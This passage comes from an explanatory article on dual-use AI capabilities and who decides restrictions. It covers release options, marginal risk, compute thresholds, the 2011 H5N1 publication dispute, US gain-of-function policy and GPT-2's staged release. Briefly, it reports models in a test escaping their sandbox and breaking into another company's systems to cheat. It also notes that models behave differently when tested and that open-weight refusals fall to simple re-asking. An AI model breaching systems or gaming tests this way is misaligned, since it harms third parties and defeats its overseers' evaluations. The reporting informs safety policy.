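# Dual-use AI capabilities and who decides which to restrict

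## What a dual-use decision involves

A capability is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends, often through the same knowledge or skill. Governments applied the term to nuclear technology, chemicals and pathogens long before anyone applied it to AI. Dual use matters for AI because frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, can now do some of this skilled work for anyone who has access to them. A developer that finds such a capability in a model has to decide whether to withhold it and from whom. Sometimes a government makes, or tries to make, that decision instead.

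Cybersecurity is the clearest case. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can fix it or use it to break in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may be a programmer preparing a patch or an intruder who has obtained someone else's software.

In biology, researchers reported in August 2026 that they had used AI models of genetic sequences to write thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. They built and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Kovac reports in *AI just created a virus not found in nature* that the technique could lead to treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections, and that some scientists fear misuse.

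The third case is AI research itself, where the harm is harder to picture. A model that writes training code and runs experiments can speed up safety work, but it can equally speed up work on a stronger model that nobody yet knows how to control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next version of those systems. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He meant a loop in which AI builds better AI with no person in a position to stop it.

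A developer cannot separate good uses from bad ones by inspecting the skill. OpenAI wrote in a post on cyber resilience that defensive and offensive cyber work often rely on the same knowledge. The difference lies in who is asking, whether they have permission, and what they do next, and a typed request reveals little of that. Refusing every doubtful request would also block legitimate users. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.5 model still turned away some authorized penetration testers, whom organizations hire to attack their own systems. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes the result as an all-or-nothing choice: deploy the model and accept some misuse, or withhold it and lose the benefits.

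### The range of restrictions

In practice developers have several choices between those two extremes. They differ most in whether the developer can change its mind afterwards.

| Choice | Who can use the ability | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build the model | Nobody, unless another developer builds it | Yes, at the cost of lost time |
| Leave the ability out | Nobody, unless users supply the missing knowledge | Yes, by further training or by restoring a removed part |
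| Use the model only internally | The developer's staff and its own AI agents | Yes |
| Give trusted access | Vetted users, such as security teams or biology laboratories | Yes, for future use |
| Release with safeguards | The public within limits, and some people beyond them | Yes, for future use |
| Publish the weights | Anyone with enough hardware | No |

The second and fifth rows are easy to confuse. A developer can leave virology out of a model by removing virology papers from its training text. Safeguards such as trained refusals and output filters leave the ability in place but block access to it, so a jailbreak (an input that defeats the safeguards) can restore access. Roland and colleagues propose storing each risky subject in a removable part of the network, so the developer could switch virology on for a vaccine laboratory and off for everyone else. They have tried this on models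 of up to 5 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that are adjusted during training), small by frontier standards.

Restricting a model to internal use prevents outsiders from using it, but the model can still reach outside systems, even with no malicious customer involved. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, the models were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. Developers can review a model before internal deployment too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that Anthropic ran a 24-hour review before it deployed Claude Mythos Preview inside the company.

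With trusted access or a safeguarded release, the developer keeps the model on machines it controls and can close an account, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. It cannot take back help a user has already received, which is why the table includes the words "for future use".

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives all of that up. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such releases "one-directional", meaning that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back. Safety training is the only protection that remains after release, and users can undo it by training the model further on a small number of harmful examples. An unsure developer therefore has good reason to start with choices it can reverse. Z.AI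 did this with GLM-5.3, giving access first to vetted security partners and then to a wider group, and releasing the full weights last.

### Marginal risk

Whether the benefits of any of these restrictions outweigh its drawbacks depends on marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. A model adds very little risk if it only repeats what someone could find with a search engine in a minute, even if its output looks alarming.

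CSIS explains the idea with ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a person or group becomes able to cause a particular harm. The ladder is everything they can use to get there, including money, training, materials and equipment, and AI may add some rungs. A state weapons program starts most of the way up and a novice near the ground, so the same model can be dangerous in the program's hands and useless to the novice. The reverse can also be true if the program already has everything the model offers. On this account, a skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens a real obstacle on a believable path to harm.

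A test score does not measure that. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of written troubleshooting problems on which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. In the paper's own study, novices worked on biology problems at a computer, some using AI models and others using only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. Based on these numbers alone, a cautious developer might withhold the model.

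In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 participants with frontier models from mid-2025 completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain why the group using them did no better.

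This result does not prove safety. Nine successes in total are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, for instance about which DNA fragments to order. The result is also dated, because models from 2026 do better. If bad advice held the novices back as much as poor manual skill did, part of the obstacle is already disappearing. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, add that the simplest route to biological misuse needs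 only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard.

The developer in this example has an alarming score and a reassuring trial, but neither shows what a newer model would do for a particular kind of user. To find out, the developer has to repeat the comparison with that model and that kind of user.

The choice of baseline can also decide the answer. In 2024 the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting open weights at that time. But every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, and Tse and colleagues warn that a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one. Including what rivals have released, or soon will, in the baseline also leads toward the replaceability claim, that restraint by one actor changes little because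 others will build or release the same thing.

### Who decides, and with what power

The researchers who do the work, company leaders and boards, outside testers, funders, regulators, security agencies and courts may have a say in a dual-use decision, but their powers vary greatly. Setting the test, applying it to a particular model, and enforcing the result are separate powers.

A company often holds all three roles. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose policy used a simple capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance that triggers stronger protection. The threshold was a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. Above that score, the developer promised to bring in a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned protections before much further development or any public release. The developer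 picked the number, would run the test, and would hold itself to the promise. Its board could overrule the managers, but the company would still be judging itself.

Outside testers mostly share in the second power. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. As a safeguard, METR had the right to tell readers about the removal. Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several organizations inside the company. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements, but their tasks do not include stopping a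 release.

Even so, applying the test takes judgment, and whoever applies it has real influence. Companies and governments base major release decisions partly on such evaluations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), although models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and may behave differently.

Researchers can decline to do a piece of work or to publish it. Funders can attach conditions to their money, which gives them influence over a university laboratory but almost none over a company that funds its own work. Regulators can enforce only what the law allows them to. Security agencies can set tests that outsiders never see. Under a US executive order of June 2026, for example, the National Security Agency judges models against a classified threshold of cyber ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*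 describes this oversight as voluntary and short of licensing, so a finding by the agency does not by itself keep a model off the market. Courts decide whether the body that enforced a technical test had the authority to do so, and seldom set a test of their own.

### The 2023 US definition and the trouble with compute

In the United States, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with broad training data, wide application and at least tens of billions of parameters. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its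 developer had added safeguards.

Because that definition describes dangerous abilities, which someone has to test for, the order based its reporting rule on training compute instead, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Until the Commerce Department wrote better criteria, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results, but they did not need its permission to release anything. A new president revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

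Training compute was a sensible stand-in for risk at the time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that larger training runs had produced more capable models, and that more capable models carried more risk. It also advised regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, notes that the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of raw data, then used 90 to 99% of total training compute, and that the compute used in this stage predicted ability fairly well.

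The link has since weakened. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to OpenAI's o1 models of September 2024, which learned through trial and reward to reason at length before answering. The small version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Such models also do better when they get more time to think about a question, and a training threshold doesn't count that computing because it happens after training. How to count training operations is also disputed. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run from the middle, and a rule has to specify whether those operations count.

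By 2026 the 10^26 threshold was missing some frontier models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25. This tenfold cut would cover more of today's models, but better training methods will keep making any fixed threshold less effective.

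Ball and Ramakrishnan conceded that nobody had found a better property of models to trigger regulation, and that experts still disagreed about how to measure dangerous properties directly. They proposed regulating large developers instead, identified by something like yearly spending on AI research, so that the rules would still apply if a company found a cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

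## The 2011 bird flu papers and oversight of dangerous biology

Much of today's dual-use oversight grew out of one dispute in biology. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use in place of people in flu studies. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin.

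H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, nearly all of them from birds. Until these experiments, nobody knew whether the virus could spread easily among mammals. The results were a warning to health officials about what might happen in nature, but they also gave anyone who wanted to start a pandemic some idea of how to do it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had funded both teams. That autumn Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

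### The advice to withhold details

US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review the two manuscripts. On November 30 the board asked *Science* to delete the methods and the specific mutations, and put the request in writing the next day, according to Bionity's *Science Editor-in-Chief Bruce Alberts on Publication of H5N1 Avian Influenza Research* (2011). The board wanted both journals to publish the general finding without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, agreed and passed the advice on. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) called the recommendations "non-binding".

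Board members explained their advice in a January 2012 article, which appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They had agreed unanimously that the harm of full publication outweighed the benefits. They gave great weight to the worst case, a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918. They did not estimate the likelihood of misuse, which they conceded was hard to judge because it depended on the intentions and abilities of people who wished to do harm. They called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences.

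The advice meant withholding the mutations from laboratories that track flu outbreaks, which were among those with the most use for them. The government therefore promised a secure way to send the details to people with a legitimate need, an arrangement AI developers would now call trusted access.

### The moratorium and the reversal

On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in work that made H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They still defended the research as safe and important. NIH and other US agencies said they would observe the pause too, and the journals held the papers back. The researchers extended the pause and ended it after a year.

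In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and shortened versions of both papers under tight security. They concluded that withholding details would not work in this case, because nobody had a system for choosing recipients in many countries and keeping the information confidential. The teams had also used standard methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The group preferred full publication, after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public. The group was not neutral, since it included people directly involved in the work.

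Fouchier also said in February that his virus was less transmissible and less deadly than the first press reports had suggested, according to MDedge. Both teams revised their papers, and HHS called the board back for March 29 and 30. Members questioned the authors and received a classified security briefing.

This time the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, but the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) specified that the paper should not appear "as currently written". The board wanted scientific clarifications first, and it opposed adding anything that would help someone build a virus both highly deadly and airborne. Some accounts describe the second vote, less precisely, as one for full publication.

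The two sides disagreed first about whether Fouchier had made a virus with both properties. The majority thought the mutations in his paper did not appear to produce one. The six dissenters thought they did, and that someone could misuse the information soon. They worried less about Kawaoka's paper because his team had used less virulent strains.

They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected knowledge of the mutations to help health officials recognize dangerous strains and choose strains for vaccines. It also feared that withholding the data would damage the United States' cooperation with countries where H5N1 was circulating. The dissenters answered that viruses in nature might evolve differently, so searching for the laboratory mutations could distract from the ones that mattered. They added that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain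 before it spread.

In *One Study, Two Paths*, Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, gave a blunter reason for the reversal. He said the board "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international channel for the details and no agency was willing to run one. Without anyone to vet recipients, the members couldn't limit the details to selected people and had to choose between publishing them and denying them to everyone. The new evidence may well have changed some votes too. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

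### Who could have stopped the papers

The board had no legal authority to control publication or require changes (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The journals could refuse a paper, and they delayed the two bird flu papers for months. After the March vote, however, *Nature*'s editor said that he intended to publish as soon as possible, subject to any legal or regulatory issues, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. US law at the time also did not prevent authors from posting such a paper on the internet themselves.

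NIH had the most power over the research, but the time to use it was years earlier, when it was deciding whether to fund the work. In an interview for Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the Dutch biosecurity researcher Koos van der Bruggen said that four or five years before announcing his results at the Malta conference, Fouchier had obtained NIH money to find out whether H5N1 could become airborne. Fouchier's laboratory had upgraded its containment for the project, and van der Bruggen knew of nobody who had accused Fouchier of breaking a rule. Fouchier had also sat on the advisory board for the Dutch biosecurity code of conduct, which asked scientists to think about misuse but did not tell them which experiments were acceptable.

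The NSABB itself said that review should happen early in a project rather than when a manuscript is ready. It had proposed a system for this in 2007. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the proposal still had no official response when the H5N1 dispute began.

The Dutch government did have legal power over publication, although the rules were not designed for scientific papers. European Union rules require an export license for some technology that could contribute to weapons, but they exempt basic research. According to van der Bruggen (2015) in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, Dutch officials saw a license as the only instrument available. Fouchier argued that his work was basic science and that requiring a license amounted to censorship. He considered submitting the paper without permission, according to GBH's *Bird Flu Scientist Has Applied for Permit to Export Research*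 (2012). That could have meant up to six years in prison, so he applied under protest in April 2012, and the government granted the license that month.

Erasmus then challenged the requirement in court. A lower court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in mid-2015 because Erasmus already had its license and so had no case to bring. The appeal court did not decide whether the exemption for basic research applied.

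The license was also a poor fit for the problem. Van der Bruggen thought a Dutch scientist publishing in a Dutch journal should not formally need one, even though readers abroad might have the article within minutes. Fouchier had already described his first results in Malta. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent expert board to advise scientists throughout a project. The government preferred to rely on its own export and biosecurity offices, which van der Bruggen said lacked independence.

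### US rules from 2012 to 2026

After the H5N1 papers, US policy moved toward reviewing such research before funding it. The debate came to center on "gain-of-function" research, a loose term for experiments that give an organism new properties. In policy disputes, the term usually refers to experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts.

| Year | Measure | Research covered | Consequence |
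|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Dual-use research policy | Work with 15 listed pathogens and toxins that could have any of seven effects | The funding agency weighs risks and benefits |
| 2013 | HHS framework for H5N1 | Making H5N1 transmissible through the air among mammals | HHS reviews the proposal against seven conditions |
| 2014 | Funding pause | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible | Federal funding stops, except for urgent needs |
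| 2017 | HHS framework for enhanced pathogens | Work expected to create a highly transmissible and highly virulent human pathogen | HHS reviews the proposal against eight criteria |
| 2024 | Government-wide policy | A broader set of pandemic and other dual-use research | Riskiest work needs department-level review |
| 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research | Agencies suspend funding and write a new policy |
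| 2026 | Policy for stopping high-risk research | Work with any biological agent that could have one of seven outcomes and cause serious harm | Federal funding ban |

The 2012 policy would have flagged both ferret projects at the proposal stage. Epstein objects that it held work that could start a pandemic to the same standard as much less dangerous work. The 2013 framework set a higher standard for such work. To reduce the conflict of interest, it moved the decision above the agency that wanted to fund the work, and a refusal at that level was final.

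Epstein thinks the most important of its seven conditions was that the new virus had to be one that could evolve naturally. Studying a virus that would never arise outside the laboratory offers little protection against a natural outbreak, and a leak could cause the kind of pandemic the research was meant to prevent.

Leaks became the main worry in 2014. Federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1. None of these accidents involved an enhanced pathogen, but they showed that even leading US laboratories made serious mistakes. One group of scientists called for limits on creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits. Another, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such work was safe and essential, and that nobody could weigh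 its benefits accurately in advance because the results were often unexpected. In October the White House paused funding for such work.

HHS kept its pause in place for more than three years, until the 2017 framework replaced it. Under that framework, reviewers considered the pathogen an experiment was likely to produce, whatever organism it started from. Some researchers objected that nobody can know this beforehand, since otherwise the experiment would be unnecessary. Epstein answers that any review meant to prevent harm has to rely on a forecast, because waiting for the result would mean doing the experiment before deciding whether to allow it.

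The bigger weakness was that few projects reached review. HHS evaluated four proposals in seven years. It approved two after changes, funded only the less risky part of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some of them probably worked at the same place. Even so, either some respondents misunderstood the definition or most of this research was escaping review, and Epstein finds neither explanation very reassuring.

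Whether the rules covered a project depended heavily on who interpreted them. NIH decided that coronavirus research it funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside both the pause and the 2017 framework, although it ordered the institute to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that this was gain-of-function research, and the NIH official Anthony Fauci denied it. Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci used it for work that met the government's definition for special review.

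The 2024 policy closed some loopholes, including the exemption for vaccine research, but dropped the condition Epstein valued most. Without it, a researcher could argue that knowledge about an invented pathogen might someday justify the risk of making it. Epstein also noticed that the policy covered modified and extinct pathogens but not pathogens designed from scratch, which AI design tools might eventually make possible.

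### From review to prohibition

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. That same month President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered a replacement for the policy. Agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics found tuberculosis an odd target for a rule about catastrophic risk, since it spreads slowly and is treatable.

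The U.S. government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), in July 2026. It bans federal money for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could also seriously harm society. Under earlier policies, dangerous proposals went to a reviewer who could approve them. The seven outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, changing which hosts it can infect, helping it resist treatment and bringing back an extinct pathogen. The policy also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems might not recognize. The 2011 ferret experiments would almost certainly fall under the ban.

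Less clear-cut proposals go to a single independent review body, which checks that they stay outside the banned category. Scientists still make the first judgment about whether their work is covered, and must attest to it in writing. Relying on that judgment was the weak point of the 2017 framework, but the new body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work is not covered. Violators can lose their current funding and be barred from new federal life-science funding for up to five years.

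Even supporters of tighter rules have doubts about the policy's wording. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, told 虎嗅网's source that it could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research. Their complaints have some basis, because the text describes research so dangerous that nobody should ever do it, yet has a footnote instructing readers to weigh the possible benefit for vaccines and treatments against the harm. A scientist planning an experiment cannot easily tell which standard will apply. Experts quoted in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) warn that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak.

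The policy gave agencies until mid-October 2026 to create the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance. Universities and other institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies have their guidance and review system in place.

All of these rules depend on federal money. An institution that takes federal life-science funding must now also look for dangerous work that others pay for and report it every year. One that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and the policy acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would need a new statute. Epstein suggests that the government might instead use its existing law on especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, which applies whoever pays. But courts could reject a definition too vague for researchers to know what it forbids.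 The same gap exists in the rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

These funding conditions hardly affect AI companies that fund their own work, and the 2026 policy does not try to restrict AI models. It allows purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern takes part. The funding rules apply once a scientist proposes to build a computer-designed agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

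## Publishing model weights, from GPT-2 to today's open models

AI researchers had their own publication dispute in February 2019, over OpenAI's language model GPT-2. The model was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and it could continue an opening line for a page in coherent prose. Even on familiar topics, though, only about half its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, along with the training data and code. It published a version less than a tenth as large.

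OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing as possible misuses, but reported no test of how much the model would add to any of them. It also said it was unsure of the decision. Some researchers could already reproduce GPT-2, so OpenAI hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the issue. Biologists and security researchers had long debated when to publish dangerous work, and OpenAI thought AI researchers would eventually have to do the same.

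### The staged release

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. It revised the models' parameter counts slightly during that time, and the table uses the later figures.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Fears about misuse of the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this good |
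| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse |

Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with outside researchers. A team at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In August, OpenAI announced the release of the 774-million-parameter version and wrote in the same post that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

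OpenAI released the full model on November 5, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). By then Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the sizes. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI considered the last increase small enough to favor release. This was a marginal-risk argument, but its baseline was the 774-million version, which OpenAI itself had published in August. The increase from the 355-million version to that baseline was more than three times as large.

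Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognized about 95% of the full model's text, although the company had estimated in August that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. OpenAI released the model anyway. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no code, instructions or cases of misuse, and it acknowledged that it could not see every threat. Nine months without a visible incident is mildly reassuring about the smaller models, but it does not show whether withholding the largest one prevented any harm.

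### The students' copy and the argument over norms

Between the August and November releases, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, trained their own model of 1.5 billion parameters and published the weights. They had never worked on language models before. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and recreated OpenAI's training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Google donated the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. On most tests their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

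The Brown graduate students who copied GPT-2 argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if the model was hard to copy, and they had just shown that it was not. They also thought defenders needed large language models, because such models were the best tool for spotting machine-written text. OpenAI's own GPT-2 detector supports this point, since it was built on Facebook's language model RoBERTa. Facebook used the students' training data in developing RoBERTa, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023). OpenAI's detector therefore depended partly on data the students had gathered because OpenAI would not share its own.

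The public argument had started much earlier. One day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release that its author felt had received little careful thought. Others pointed out that society had coped with Photoshop. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that media had never been so easy to fake, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. On this view, getting researchers into the habit of considering misuse before they published mattered more than the harm GPT-2 itself could do.

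The plan failed to keep models of GPT-2's size out of public hands, because other groups had released larger ones by November, before OpenAI finished. OpenAI went through with the last stage partly to give later developers a complete example. The plan was more successful in setting a norm. Grover's creators held back their largest versions, Hugging Face decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model, and the startup AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. But developers who disagreed with the norm could ignore it, as the students had shown. OpenAI itself soon switched from staged releases to selling access, and did not publish another language model's weights until August 2025.

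Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, grew warier of its reasoning. In remarks that Willison (2024) collected, he warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, because governments rarely give back the powers they receive. He still supported the announcement's milder request that governments monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically.

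### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the ability to monitor how people use it, as well as the power to withdraw it. A company that runs the model as a service can look for suspicious patterns in an account's activity, but someone who downloads the weights runs the model on their own hardware.

A model's trained refusals are published along with its weights, but they are easy to overcome. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, it occasionally refused hacking tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, reports that simple techniques defeated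 the safeguards of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in that comparison, but AISI does not, and it also found open models' refusals easy to overcome.

Users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they train it for a new purpose. License terms do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models although the license prohibited military use.

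Many users want the developer to lack this control. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to anyone, and the developer cannot later change or retire the hospital's copy.

### Later decisions about release

In 2024 the NTIA, part of the US Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights and proposed monitoring them. It wanted officials to collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and keep the option of acting later. That was reasonable for the models of the time. Nearly two years later, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, in the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

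OpenAI returned to publishing model weights in 2025, with much more testing than in 2019. It promised to assess the new model under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, and then delayed the release for safety reasons. Since users can remove safety training, OpenAI tried to find out what a skilled attacker could do with the model once that training was gone. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as they could make it at dangerous biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. OpenAI published the weights on August 5 as gpt-oss-120b.

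This is a far better test than imagining misuse, because it measures the model after roughly the changes an attacker would make. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran the test and made the decision. The result also depends on the training methods its researchers had in 2025, and an attacker can apply better methods to the same weights years later.

Özcan and colleagues wanted common standards in place of such company-by-company judgments. They work at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, and wrote their proposal shortly before gpt-oss came out, though it circulated as a preprint only in February 2026. Developers would publish a model as openly as its demonstrated safety allowed:

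- Most models would stay open to everyone.
- For a model above a safety threshold that still had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download the weights. Biomedical databases such as UK Biobank already vet users this way.
- Other researchers could work with a risky model in a closed environment, without ever holding the weights.
- Some models might never be safe enough to open at all.

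Government AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as chemical weapons would help set the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues leave them the hard part, choosing the actual numbers. Verified downloads also share a weakness with UK Biobank's data sharing, since one careless or dishonest researcher could leak the file.

Özcan and colleagues' best argument is an inconsistency from 2025. Anthropic had flagged Claude Opus 4 as a possible aid to weapons development, yet DeepSeek published an updated R1 with few restrictions at about the same time. They describe R1 as the more capable model, but Epoch AI scores the two about level on its general index, at 142 for R1 and 143 for Opus 4. Neither comparison measures help with weapons. Still, the two developers handled models of similar general ability in opposite ways, and there was no common standard for judging which was right.

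Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open models, but they keep some models closed and delay releasing the weights of others. Alibaba has released the weights of many of its Qwen models but offers Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as services, according to Epoch AI's records. Moonshot, a Beijing developer, announced Kimi K3 and promised to release the weights later. Z.AI let security partners use GLM-5.3 before it released the weights. Of these decisions, only Z.AI's was clearly about safety. Alibaba may just want to charge for its best models. China's 2023 rules for generative AI cover both open and closed models, but they deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with dangerous abilities.

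### How far open models trail closed ones

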